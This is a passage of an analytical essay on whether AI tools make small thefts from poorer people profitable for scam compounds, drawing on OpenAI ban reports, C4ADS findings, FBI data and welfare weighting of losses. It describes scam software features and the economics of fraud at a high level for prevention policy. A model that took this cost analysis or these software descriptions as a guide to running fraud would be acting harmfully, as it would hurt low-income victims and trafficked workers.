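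Few of these people would have interested a manager who wanted victims with $3,000 to lose. If Koorimannil worked 455 hours that month, as Akshit did in Cambodia, he approached a new person every 33 seconds and had no time to find out what anyone earned. His compound presumably sorted people after they replied.

The records therefore show whom he tried to reach, but they are weak evidence of whom the compound robbed. The Associated Press calls all 50,000 people "victims", but most of them probably never answered, and it doesn't report how many paid. Its reporters also picked which occupations to mention, perhaps for variety. A random hundred names from the records would be better evidence of the targets' incomes than the ten they chose, though a job title is only a rough guide to income. The German painter probably earns several times what the Kurdish tailor does, and a farmer with little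 cash may have animals to sell.

Targeting people of modest means isn't new either. The 2021 operation targeted people in Vietnam, but its workers were Vietnamese and wrote to people in their own country. A compound in the Philippines that police raided in March 2024 was similarly specialised, with a script aimed at Chinese nationals, according to the Associated Press (2025). Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, wrote to people in Kyrgyzstan and Germany in the same month. Translation let him approach both richer and poorer people, and at that volume he didn't need to choose between them.

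### What the software does and what it costs

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of software that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes KT Smart Translation, a program that lets a worker log in to accounts on 14 social media platforms and translates between more than 100 languages using ChatGPT and three other services. Supervisors can read the chats in Chinese. Its chatbot helps the worker pass as an engineer, for example, by storing facts about the profession and suggesting replies.

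The other set, 007TG, had 13 products. One of them, SCRM Champion, gathered chats from 15 platforms on one screen, drafted automatic replies, and let users check whether a colleague had already contacted someone. Another monitored workers by taking random screenshots of their desktops and writing reports for managers.

In the profit formula, most of this lowers the conversation cost c, because one worker can handle more people. It also widens the supply of workers, since a compound can now assign someone who speaks only Oromo to a target in Poland. KT's own menus come in Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic and Oromo, among other languages, presumably because the workers speak them.

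C4ADS found no price for either set of software, though customers could pay for KT in cryptocurrency and there was a trial version. The missing price probably doesn't matter much. If 2% of Koorimannil's 50,000 people replied, a hypothetical subscription of $100 a month would add ten cents to the cost of each reply and raise L* from $179 to $193. A hypothetical $500 subscription would raise it to $250. A subscription would have to cost well over $1,000 a month before the software lost most of its advantage over a worker who spends four hours on each reply.

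The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation* reports that the buyers of the software took in tens of millions of dollars, according to the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs. That figure doesn't show who lost the money, or how much the same scammers would have taken without the software.

Compounds still seem to be using AI to assist their workers rather than replace them. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports on an August 2026 talk in which Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated several AI tools and stressed that they help a person do the scamming. If he is right, the threshold for most compounds today is closer to the $179 for a worker with software than the $86 for an LLM alone. A long conversation with someone who could lose $100 would then still not be worthwhile for scammers.

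### Fake jobs in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Urdu

OpenAI can see what scammers type into ChatGPT, so its reports on the accounts it bans are the best evidence on which languages scammers use. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a task scam, probably run from Cambodia, that generated job offers in English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The promised pay was implausibly high, at more than $5 per TikTok like, when some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate between these languages and Chinese.

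The messages in Kinyarwanda are the clearest sign yet that a Cambodian scam tried to defraud people in a very poor country, because Kinyarwanda is the language of Rwanda, where few people have hundreds of dollars to lose. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the messages were in Kinyarwanda or Swahili, or whether anyone who received one paid. The one text message it traced went to British phone numbers, and the one payment request it published was for £20 (about $27) in cryptocurrency. The language of a message also doesn't establish where its recipient lives, since a speaker of Haitian Creole, for example, may live in Florida.

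OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes an earlier case in which accounts, apparently in Cambodia, translated chats between Urdu and English for a fake job writing five-star reviews. This case is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say which side spoke Urdu. The victims may have, but Cambodian compounds could equally have had Urdu-speaking workers write to English speakers. The advertised pay of $300 a day would suit an American target better than a Pakistani one. The victims were often sceptical, and OpenAI thinks few of them paid.

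The messages in Kinyarwanda are hard to reconcile with the estimate. Even with an LLM, the task scam had an L* of $343, mainly because the scammer pays people before they pay anything. But according to reports that OpenAI cites, some of the companies behind "Wrong Number" charged new recruits a substantial fee to join, then used part of the money to pay existing "employees". The messages also encouraged people to recruit others.

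Both changes lower the threshold L*. If the scammer pays out $9 only to people who have already paid a fee, there is only one payout per victim, and L* falls to about $99 at the base values. If the recruits also find the next recruits, so that reaching people costs the scammer nothing, L* falls to about $27, which a mobile money customer could lose. Friends are probably also more persuasive than strangers, which would lower L* further. But schemes that pay old members with new members' money are much older than LLMs, so AI may contribute little more than translation here.

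### When scammers choose richer people

OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, the fake dating agency in Indonesia, seems to show the opposite. According to OpenAI, the scammers aimed their adverts at men interested in "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining", and used ChatGPT to write daily reports that included their estimates of what each victim could still pay. A victim who could pay the $1,200 demanded in one of their letters would have been worth a worker's time even before AI.

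Other scammers have been as selective. An earlier romance-baiting network that OpenAI banned looked for American doctors and other medical workers in their forties, often by replying to their posts about golf. Workers at Boshang, the Golden Triangle compound whose internal chats WIRED obtained, pursued Indian-American men. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) describes Okindo, a Kenyan held in a compound, who used ChatGPT to pose as a wealthy investor and write to American real estate agents. He found them on property websites and approached dozens each week.

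Koorimannil approached more people in an hour than Okindo did in a week, although both were trafficked workers using American AI. The way each compound reached people may explain much of the difference. Okindo had to spend time finding each target by hand, so it made sense to choose promising ones. The Date Bait scammers paid for adverts, so they had reason to show them to men with money. Koorimannil's messages went out in bulk and cost almost nothing each, so his compound had no reason to leave out a sheep farmer. If this explanation is right, cheap conversation widens the range of victims only where reaching them is also cheap, which is consistent with the formula.

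The Date Bait case is also weaker evidence than it seems that scammers ignored poorer people. Men who click on pictures of yachts may only wish they were rich, and OpenAI describes the targets as young. The scammers used their estimates of each man's means to decide how much to ask for, then took as much as he could send, so they could take $100 from one man and $1,200 from another. The reports would show whether the scammers dropped poorer men or asked them for less, but OpenAI published only an excerpt.

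Cryptocurrency payments show little sign of a shift to small thefts. Chainalysis figures reported in Asia Times show that the average payment to impersonation scams grew by more than 600% compared with 2024, while the scams grew by more than 1,400%. But these figures exclude mobile money and bank transfers, which poor people are more likely to use, and a few very large thefts can raise the average even as small ones multiply.

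Scammers can target several kinds of victim at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that ran fake investments, romances, gambling sites and police fines. Its members wrote about individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the network asked others only for a deposit to release a gambling bonus. The average loss across such a network is therefore a poor guide to the smallest theft it can profit from.

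### American losses by age

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts just over a million complaints of online crime and $20.9 billion in losses in 2025. People aged 60 and over made 20% of the complaints and lost $7.7 billion, 37% of the total. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties.

Older Americans' losses also rose much faster, by 59% in a year, compared with about 12% for everyone else, including people who gave no age. If cheap conversation were mainly making poorer people worth defrauding, one would expect the growth to be among people with less to lose, but older Americans tend to have savings and home equity.

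The FBI publishes no figures by income, though, and age is a poor substitute because many Americans over 60 live on small pensions. The FBI's state figures don't help much either. Complainants over 60 lost an average of about $20,400 in West Virginia, one of the poorest states, and $63,400 in California, but $20,800 in Massachusetts, one of the richest. Poorer victims are also less likely to complain.

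One part of the FBI's figures does move in the expected direction. Complaints about investment fraud, the category that includes most romance-baiting, grew faster than losses. The average loss rose slightly among people over 60, from about $194,000 to $208,000, but fell by a quarter for everyone else, from about $123,000 to $91,500. Scammers may have started to pursue people with less money, or people with smaller losses may have become more willing to report them. Even $91,500 is many times what a poor household could lose, so if scammers are moving down the income scale, they have mostly reached middle-income people.

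### How much of this is AI?

The FBI also marks complaints that mention AI. In 2025 there were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, and they made up 6% of investment fraud complaints. The 2026 paper *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that 85% of investment fraud losses fall in a cryptocurrency category that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. An analyst could therefore attribute either 6% of investment fraud complaints or 85% of investment fraud losses to AI from the same data.

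The FBI says the figure is low because many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is likely, since victims see only fluent messages, and the compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI all said that workers used ChatGPT every day. But victims who don't recognise AI would produce the same low figure whether its use was rare or universal, so the FBI's count can't show how common it is. Even an exact count of scams that used AI would overstate how many AI caused, because a worker who polishes a sentence in ChatGPT may well have stolen the same money without it.

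Complaints that mention AI do not consistently involve smaller losses. In investment fraud, their average loss was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all such complaints. In romance fraud, it was about $30,000, compared with $40,000 overall. People who recognise AI may differ from other victims in age, education and wealth, so neither gap is strong evidence about the scammers.

TRM Labs tries to measure criminal use of AI directly with an index, which rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, most steeply for scams and hacking. The index combines how common AI is in each kind of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how sophisticated the use is. None of these components measures who is targeted, so the index could double without any poorer people being targeted.

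### Phones and raids

Even if poorer people are losing more to scammers, AI might not be the reason. The value of mobile money transactions roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025. Suppose a country has a million poor mobile money users, and 2% of them lose money to fraud each year. If the number of users doubles, the number of victims also doubles, from 20,000 to 40,000, even if scammers change nothing. Counting victims per thousand users removes most of this effect, but not all of it, because people who have just opened an account may be easier to fool than those who have had one for years.

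Smartphones matter more for long frauds, because a compound can't spend four days courting someone who has no messaging app. Poorer people are buying their first smartphones, and so becoming reachable on WhatsApp and Telegram, at the same time as scammers are getting better software. A rise in victims in Kyrgyzstan or Rwanda could come from either change.

Police raids also make the evidence harder to interpret. Myanmar's military demolished much of KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, in October 2025. According to Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation*, some phones and other devices that had been active there shortly before the demolition were detected in January 2026 at a new site near Hpakalu. Satellite images show at least 25 new or much larger compounds in Myanmar since the crackdown. The device data covers only a sample of devices that share their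 location, so it can show that some scammers moved but not how many.

A compound that moves after a raid may lose workers, buy others who speak different languages, and change its targets. If it also installs new software, its victims before and after the raid will differ for several reasons. Raids could also produce changes that look like effects of AI. A compound that loses its best English speakers might target people in poorer countries for a few months only because its remaining workers can write to them.

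### Before and after ChatGPT

Researchers can compare fraud before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without knowing which scams used AI, but the studies that do this have weak controls. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) used weekly reports to Chainabuse, a website for reporting cryptocurrency crime. The number of weekly reports was already rising by about four each week. After the release, it jumped by about 720, from a starting level of around 530, and then grew faster than before.

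An immediate jump is odd because scammers would need time to learn a new tool, so a slower rise over the following months would look more like adoption. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in November 2022, which left many people newly suspicious of their investments and gave scammers a new story. The study has no comparison group affected by FTX but not by ChatGPT, and it doesn't break down the reports by country or income.

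Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 message exchanges that people posted to four Reddit communities about scams between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation, such as romances, fake jobs and "wrong number" texts, roughly doubled each year, while those that only try to get the recipient to click a link grew by 57% a year. We would expect this difference if conversations became cheaper for scammers to hold.

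A change in what people post on Reddit would also produce an apparent shift toward conversational scams. More than half of the exchanges date from 2025, which may partly reflect more people posting. More posting alone wouldn't favour one kind of scam, but two of the communities are devoted to stringing scammers along for fun, and a long, silly conversation makes a better post than a link to a fake toll payment. Most of the posters live in the United States and Canada, and the study left out messages that weren't in English, so it can't show whether conversational scams have spread to poorer countries.

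Surveys of people who use mobile money and similar services give two rough comparisons for those countries. The share who had met a fraud attempt in the past year was almost the same in Kenya in 2021 and 2025, but rose from 49% to 61% in Uganda. The Kenyan result fits the calculation that local callers found poor people profitable to defraud long before AI, so AI had little to add. The Ugandan rise might come from cheaper scams, new users or differences between the two samples. Neither comparison counts how many attempts each person received, so the Kenyan figure would barely have changed even if a typical person went from one attempt a month to five.

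Studies of criminal forums mostly find that AI has had a small effect. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts and found that AI had caused little disruption to the technical side of cybercrime. It had made the most difference to social media bots, the writing of first messages, and some romance scams. Many of the early users ran large schemes that earn a little from each target, which seem the most likely kind to steal from poorer people. The frauds that the estimate covers are therefore among the exceptions to the study's general finding.

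*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied posts and comments from 2018 to early 2026 in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit. Talk of AI had spread quickly in communities devoted to hacking, stolen cards and general fraud techniques, but hardly at all in those devoted to banks and money laundering. That fits the idea that AI cuts the cost of preparing a fraud but does little to change the cash-out share m.

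The result is weaker evidence about conversations with victims. The stage that Sundriyal and colleagues call execution contains only one community, which is about getting past banks' security, and none of the nine communities is about courting strangers or running fake jobs. Forum posts also cover only what people discuss there, and a compound that buys its software through Telegram has no need to discuss it on Dread.

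### Data that would settle the question

A dataset that could settle the question would have one row for each person a scammer approached, including those who never replied. Each row would give the date and language of the first message, the person's country and income, the length of the conversation, the sum requested and the sum paid. It would also show whether software wrote the messages, translated them or was not used. Researchers could then calculate r, q and L directly for each income group.

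Nobody has all of this data, but parts of it exist. KT records the chats that pass through it, and Chinese police have seized the website of a similar tool. A scammer eventually has to tell the victim where to send the money, so the same wallet number appears in the chat and in the mobile money provider's records. A provider working with police could match the chats to its records and estimate each victim's income from the money that came into the victim's wallet before the scammer's first message. It could then publish the results by income group without naming anyone.

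Survey results can depend on whether victims' income is measured before or after the fraud. Denver7's *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* describes Mitchell Gordon, a 77-year-old who paid $200 on a fake government refund site and lost $45,000 within eight days of trying to cancel. He says he went from the middle class to poverty. A survey that asked about his income afterwards would record a poor victim, and enough cases like his would make it look as if scammers had started to target poor people.

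The data would have to begin well before November 2022 and include people whom AI affected less. Speakers of different languages might provide that comparison. LLMs presumably wrote convincing English some time before they wrote convincing Kinyarwanda, so if AI matters, long frauds should have grown first among English speakers and later in Rwanda. Smartphones spread on a different schedule, which would help separate their effect from AI's. Another comparison is possible because 007TG shut down in December 2025, after saying that hackers had crippled its servers. If its customers' conversations dropped sharply that month and those of KT's customers didn't, the software was making a real difference to scammers. However, Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace that many scammers used, wound down at about the same time, which would make the result harder to interpret.

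The size of the thefts would show which expectation was right. On the base figures, long frauds should grow mostly among thefts of $86 to $959, which are profitable with an LLM but not with a human worker. Growth mostly above $959 would suggest that scammers were using AI to find richer people. If thefts in both ranges grew in step with the number of smartphones, AI would have changed little.

A survey could test part of this without chat logs, but it would need a larger sample than existing surveys have. If 9% of poorer users lose money in a year, as in Uganda, an analyst would need about 1,600 poorer users in each round to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%. The poorer half of an existing survey's sample is only about 500 people, so the rate would have to rise to nearly 15% before an analyst could reliably tell the change from chance.

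## Turning money lost into harm by income group

Better data on the size of thefts would show whom scammers rob, but total dollars lost would still measure the harm poorly. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that scams cost individuals at least $68 billion in 2025. The average loss was $5,578 and the median $500. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) reports that 56% of the scams took $500 or less. Even if each of those had taken the full $500, they would make up only 5% of the money. A policy that stopped all of these smaller scams, more than half of all scams, could therefore leave the national total almost unchanged.

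The totals are uncertain. The Aspen Institute (2025) puts the annual cost to American consumers at $196 billion, nearly three times Gallup's figure. Even a more accurate total would give one American over 60 with the average loss in the FBI's figures ($38,500) the same weight as 1,750 Ugandans who each lose $22.

### Weighing a loss by what the victim lives on

A simple correction is to divide the loss by the victim's monthly spending. Someone who lives on $100 a month and loses $50 has lost 50% of a month's spending. Someone who lives on $5,000 a month and loses $1,000 has lost 20%. By this measure, the first loss is 2.5 times as harmful, although the amount is one-twentieth as large.

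The percentage treats every dollar taken from the same person as equally harmful, but losing the last $10 of food money hurts more than losing the first $10 of spare cash. Economists often deal with this by assuming logarithmic utility, which means that each equal percentage cut in spending hurts equally. A fall from $100 to $50 then hurts as much as a fall from $5,000 to $2,500. If C is monthly spending and L is the loss, the harm is

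harm = ln(C / (C − L))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The $50 theft scores ln 2, or 0.69, and the $1,000 theft scores ln 1.25, or 0.22, so the smaller theft weighs about three times as much. Everyone who shares the budget bears the cut, so an analyst who knows the size of the household should multiply the score by it.

L is the loss after any refund, whereas the scammer's profit depends on the amount stolen. This matters because poorer victims recover less. Aditi Routh and Ying Lei Toh, economists at the Kansas City Fed, compared Americans who couldn't pay a $400 emergency expense in cash with those who could and also had three months' expenses saved. Excluding credit card fraud, 4.6% of the first group had fraud losses in 2023 that they never fully recovered, versus 1.6% of the second. Fraud itself may have put some people in the first group, so the gap probably overstates how much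 poverty raises the risk.

The logarithm is a convention, and some estimates put more weight on the poor. The weight depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An elasticity of 1 gives the logarithm. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise public spending, adopts 1 but also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.3, the $50 theft weighs 11 times as much as the $1,000 theft, and at 1.5 it weighs 25 times as much. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, has in the past allowed for the idea that doubling a poor person's income is worth more than doubling a rich person's, while Founders Pledge's *We should value income doublings equally across time and place* argues for equal weight, as the logarithm implies.

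Scores of this kind can also help a regulator compare fraud prevention with other uses of public money. GiveWell assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 100 to averting a death, based partly on a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. Halving someone's spending for a month, as the $50 theft does, loses a twelfth of the value gained by doubling it for a year, so 1,200 such thefts would weigh as much as one death. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that also uses the logarithm, values a year of healthy life at two log units of annual income, which is equivalent to about 35 such thefts.

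### Savings, loans and the one-month assumption

The formula assumes that the whole loss falls on one month's spending, but a victim with savings can spread it out. If both victims spread their losses evenly over a year, the $50 theft from the person living on $100 a month would score 0.51 instead of 0.69, and the $1,000 theft would score 0.20 instead of 0.22. However long victims take, the score never falls below the share of a month's spending that they lost, which is 0.5 for the $50 theft and 0.2 for the $1,000 theft.

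Borrowing also spreads the loss, but it can do more harm than it prevents. Some of the Ugandans whose posts Nsengiyumva collected described mobile loans of 100,000 shillings that paid out only 80,000 but had to be repaid in full with interest. On those terms, someone who needs $50 has to borrow $62.50. Even before interest, repaying it in one month raises the score to 0.98, and repaying it over three months brings it to 0.70, about the same as not borrowing.

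The World Bank's Findex survey gives a rough idea of how many people can spread a loss over time. Klapper and colleagues report that 56% of adults in low- and middle-income countries could raise emergency money equal to 5% of their country's national income per person within 30 days without much difficulty. The share was the same in 2021. If 56% of victims spread the $50 loss over a year and the rest took it in one month, the average score would be 0.59.

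That average could be too high or too low. Even in Malawi, one of the poorest countries surveyed, the sum in the question was 54,000 kwachas, or about $31 at the official exchange rate. That is more than the median theft in any of Innovations for Poverty Action's surveys, so some people who couldn't raise it could still absorb a typical loss. But poorer victims have less to fall back on than the average adult. Only 15% of people in the poorest 40% of households would turn to savings, compared with 26% of everyone else. Nearly all the adults who rely on savings say they could get the money. Family and friends are the most common source, but about half of those who rely on them say the money would be very hard to get. More of these people also have accounts that a thief can reach. CGAP's *Beyond Account Access* reports that account ownership in these countries rose from 42% of adults in 2011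 to 75%.

The one-month version breaks down for large losses. A theft of $86 from someone living on $96 a month scores 2.26, and a theft of the full $96 scores infinity. In practice people borrow, sell something or eat with relatives, so an analyst should spread any loss above about half a month's spending over several months, and the loss of a lifetime's savings over years. Suppose a retired person loses $45,000, as Mitchell Gordon did, and makes it up by cutting spending from $3,000 a month to $2,625 for ten years. That loss scores 16, about the same as 72 thefts of $20 from people who live on $100 a month. Large thefts from older Americans therefore still matter after weighting by income.

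### Three illustrative scenarios

The three expectations about AI can now be compared in harm as well as dollars, using only illustrative figures. The comparison covers three groups of a million adults each: mobile money customers who live on $100 a month, poor people in a rich country who live on $1,000, and well-off people who live on $5,000. In each group, 6% lose money to a scam every year, matching Gallup's rate for American adults and the rate among digital finance users in Tanzania and Bangladesh.

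The typical victim loses $20 in the first group, $300 in the second and $500 in the third. *The Impact of Fraud on Financial Inclusion in the UK* (Abbasova and Subramanian, 2026) found a median loss of £299.50, or about $400, among British victims with household incomes below £40,000. The $300 is a guess, set lower than that because the second group is poorer.

If scams spread to poorer people, another 30,000 mobile money customers lose $20 each and another 30,000 poor people in the rich country lose $300 each. If scammers pursue richer people harder, another 20,000 well-off people lose $2,000 each. If little changes, the number of victims rises by 5% in every group. Each cell in the table gives the money lost in a year and then the harm, which is the sum of the victims' scores, assuming each loss falls in one month.

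| Illustrative case | Mobile money customers | Poor people in a rich country | Well-off people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1.2m; 13,400 | $18m; 21,400 | $30m; 6,300 | $49.2m; 41,100 |
| Added if scams spread downward | $0.6m; 6,700 | $9m; 10,700 | none | $9.6m; 17,400 |
| Added if scammers pursue richer people | none | none | $40m; 10,200 | $40m; 10,200 |
| Added if little changes | $0.06m; 700 | $0.9m; 1,100 | $1.5m; 300 | $2.5m; 2,100 |

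Mobile money customers account for 2% of the money lost to fraud today but bear about a third of the harm. Targeting richer people would add four times as much in losses as expanding to poorer people, but about 40% less harm. To do as much harm by targeting the well-off, scammers would have to take $2,000 each from 34,000 additional people, or $68 million in all.

The downward spread still does nearly twice as much harm if every victim absorbs the loss over a year, and more than six times as much if the elasticity is 1.5. The ranking reverses only if the elasticity is below about 0.75, which is lower than any of the Treasury's three figures.

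It is more sensitive to how the large thefts are distributed. If the same scammers took life savings instead of $2,000 at a time, about 1,100 victims like the retired person above would together suffer as much harm as all 60,000 new victims of the downward spread. A regulator therefore needs to know how many people lose the money they live on, which an average loss doesn't show.

The table also depends on invented victim counts, so it can't show which outcome is likely. An analyst with local figures can replace these counts one income group at a time.

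### Debt, lost stock and distress

A theft can do damage long after the month in which it happens. Gallup found that 46% of American households that had been scammed called it at least a moderate financial hardship, as did 58% of those with incomes below $80,000. Even among households that got all their money back, 38% reported at least moderate hardship, presumably because their bills came due before the refund arrived. The survey relies on victims' own judgment, and banks, phone companies and Meta helped fund it, but it includes many victims who never complained to the authorities.

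Abbasova and Subramanian found the same pattern with smaller losses. One low-income British victim lost £50, couldn't pay that month's bills and ended up with a worse credit score. Another lost between £100 and £499 and borrowed money to pay the rent. Of the low-income victims who had lost money, 43% said the fraud had affected their ability to pay essential bills "quite a bit" or "a great deal". A lower credit score adds to the harm by making the next loan more expensive or harder to get.

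Fraud against people who trade for a living may take the money they use to buy stock. Suppose a market trader makes a 10% weekly profit on her stock and loses $22 that she would have spent on it. She then earns $2.20 less each week until she replaces the money. If that takes three months, she loses another $29, which is more than the thief took. Selling assets does similar damage. Klapper and colleagues report that 22% of adults in low-income countries would sell something to raise emergency money, compared with 5% in upper-middle-income countries. Nobody seems to have measured how often mobile money fraud takes working capital, so any estimate of harm to self-employed people has a serious gap.

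Trying to recover the money also takes time. The Kansas City Fed economists found that about 22% of the most financially vulnerable fraud victims spent 40 hours or more on it, twice the share among the most financially secure. An hourly worker who misses work to do this may lose a week's pay and still recover nothing.

Distress is harder to put in the formula because it may not depend much on the amount lost. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in affected households said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, as did 65% of those whose relative or housemate was the main victim. If being deceived hurts about equally at any income, an analyst should count victims as well as scores. The downward spread in the table adds 60,000 victims and the pursuit of richer people adds 20,000, so counting victims would widen the gap between the two.

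### When people stop trusting mobile money

Some people respond to fraud by keeping their money elsewhere. During the 2025 campaign about thefts from Airtel Money in Uganda, one user in Nsengiyumva's collection withdrew 5 million shillings (about $1,400) after reading a frightening post. Another stopped keeping more than 2,000 shillings (56 cents) in the account. Neither described being robbed. *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* (2026), based on interviews in three countries, found that 48 participants feared scams, partly because of news reports and other people's stories. One would keep a large sum in a bank but not in mobile money. Fear also deters people who have never joined. According to CGAP, 18% of adults without accounts worry about the safety of mobile money, and the share is 26% in Central Africa.

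Keeping a small balance is a sensible defence because it limits how much a thief can take, and if enough customers did it, some frauds would become unprofitable. But cash at home is also easy to steal, and sending it to a relative in another town takes time and bus fares. If someone gives up mobile money for a year and the inconvenience costs 2% of their spending, the harm is 12 × ln(1/0.98), or 0.24, slightly more than the 0.22 for losing $20 from $100. On that assumption, each customer who leaves out of fear adds about as much harm as another victim, and one well-publicised theft might frighten many people.

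Leaving mobile money could also make households less able to cope with the next emergency. In low- and middle-income countries, 31% of adults would turn first to relatives and friends for emergency money, and mobile money is a quick way to send it. A family that has stopped using it may have to absorb a loss in one month that it could otherwise have spread over several.

How many people leave mobile money is unknown. Nsengiyumva's users were taking part in a protest. Mobile money has kept growing, so the number leaving must be small compared with that growth. Some of the Ugandans had moved to the rival provider MTN, which harms them much less than giving up mobile money.

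British evidence suggests that refunds may not restore trust. Among the victims Abbasova and Subramanian surveyed who had lost money, 62% of those who got a full refund and 63% of those who got none trusted financial services less but hadn't switched to cash. About a quarter of all the victims surveyed had trouble keeping or opening accounts and had also either lost trust or moved towards cash. The survey had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have lost trust anyway. Its results also conflict with the Payment Systems Regulator's finding that refunds increase trust among British victims generally. People with little money may lose trust even if they are refunded, because they have to get through the weeks before the refund arrives.

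### The workers in the compounds

The total should also count harm to the people who type the messages. Houtti and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that criminal organisations force hundreds of thousands of people to carry out scams, often after luring them abroad with false job offers. Most of these people are poor, which is why they accept the offers.

The network around Poipet that OpenAI banned in 2026 used ChatGPT to recruit and manage its own staff as well as to target victims. It made adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, housing and work permits, and kept records of workers' debts, fines, salary deductions and loan repayments. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, but OpenAI couldn't establish the circumstances of any particular worker.

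The logarithm can't measure the harm to workers held in scam compounds, because captivity and beatings are not cuts in spending. GiveWell acknowledges that it hasn't yet modelled effects on autonomy and mental health in depth. A stand-in is better than leaving the workers out, which would count their harm as zero. If a year in a compound is as bad as losing half a year of healthy life, it scores 12 at Open Philanthropy's rate, as much as 54 mobile money thefts of $20. A worker who meets a $10,000 monthly quota by taking $3,000 from each victim defrauds about 40 people a year. If each victim lives on $5,000 a month and takes the loss in one month, their combined score is about 37. The worker's suffering would then be about a quarter of the total harm to worker and victims.

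AI could reduce this suffering by replacing forced labour. If an LLM holds the conversations, an operator has less reason to buy, house and guard people. Using the stand-in value, holding 1,450 fewer people captive for a year would offset all the harm that the downward spread adds in the table. The gain would come mainly from traffickers recruiting fewer people. Captives who are no longer needed to run scams won't necessarily go home, because the compound can still sell or ransom them.

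AI might instead make each captive more profitable. A worker who costs a compound about $2,300 a month and brings in $10,000 might bring in $30,000 with software that triples the number of people the worker defrauds. The compound would then have reason to buy more workers and hold them longer. Translation software also lets traffickers recruit in poorer places than before.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether fraud grows faster than each worker's output. Suppose software lets one worker handle three times as many conversations. Compounds would then need a third fewer workers if total conversations doubled, and a third more if they quadrupled. A shortage of mule accounts or of people who reply would limit total conversations and so reduce the demand for captives, while cheap outreach and plentiful victims would increase both.

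The evidence so far favours the second possibility, at least for compounds that already hold workers. These compounds still seem to use AI mostly to assist their workers, and the Poipet network was using it while recording its workers' debts. But nobody seems to have measured whether the number of captives per victim is changing.

Researchers might detect AI's effect on demand for captive workers sooner from their prices than from headcounts. If AI makes captives more profitable, compounds should be willing to pay more for them, and if it replaces them, prices should fall. Translation software should also shrink the premium that compounds pay for skilled Mandarin speakers. Researchers would have to compare places with and without recent raids, because a raid that removes workers can raise the price of those who remain.

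## Choosing measures that make small thefts unprofitable again

A measure protects people with little money if it raises the break-even loss, L*, above what they can lose. The table compares changes of similar size, a halving or a doubling, in two frauds run with an LLM. These are the long text fraud of the base case and the call from a foreign compound asking a mobile money customer for a processing fee.

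| One change at a time | L*, text fraud | L*, mobile money fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $86 | $14 |
| Half of the messages or calls never arrive | $157 | $15 |
| The AI conversation costs twice as much | $93 | $20 |
| Half as many people pay | $164 | $21 |
| The provider stops half of the payments | $171 | $28 |
| The penalty cost doubles to $10 per victim | $93 | $21 |

Stopping payments raises L* most in both frauds because it happens last. By then the scammer has paid for the messages, the failed conversations and the account, so losing half of the takings doubles L* whatever those costs were. In the text fraud, blocking messages raises L* nearly as much, since the scammer spends most of their money finding someone who will pay. It has almost no effect on L* in the mobile money call, where the $5 penalty makes up half of the cost per victim.

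The typical Ugandan victim loses $22, and only stopping payments raises the foreign call's L* above that. It would also raise L* for a local caller without AI from $12 to about $23. Measures reinforce one another. Blocking half of the messages and stopping half of the payments would together raise the text fraud's L* to $314. But few trials have found effects as large as a halving.

### Phone numbers and adverts

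Strict registration of SIM cards makes phone numbers harder to buy in bulk, which helps explain why verification codes for fake accounts cost so much more in Japan than in Russia. If a platform blocks each number after 100 messages, the Russian price of 8 cents per code raises the text fraud's L* from $86 to $91, and the Japanese price of $4.93 raises it to $438.

The larger figure applies only where scammers need a local number. Elsewhere they can buy a Russian one, and mobile money fraudsters already use SIM cards registered in other people's names. Registration can also hurt honest customers, because someone without identity documents may lose both phone service and a mobile money wallet. A higher SIM price would hurt them less, since a customer pays it once and a scammer pays it again each time a number is blocked.

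Governments have begun to make platforms pay for scam adverts. The Associated Press reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and Singapore now require companies to do more against scams or face financial penalties. Under the EU's rules, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, an online platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after being told about it is liable to payment providers that have refunded victims. This would make it expensive for platforms to ignore valid reports, as Meta's staff estimated the company mostly did in 2023.

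The weakness is that a platform owes nothing if no payment provider has refunded the victim, and the new refund for payments that victims approve themselves is for people tricked by fraudsters posing as the provider's own staff. A platform may therefore owe nothing for a fake job advert used to take €50 from someone looking for work. European rules also give platforms no direct reason to check adverts shown in Kenya or Indonesia, and scammers who lose access to Europeans could advertise there instead.

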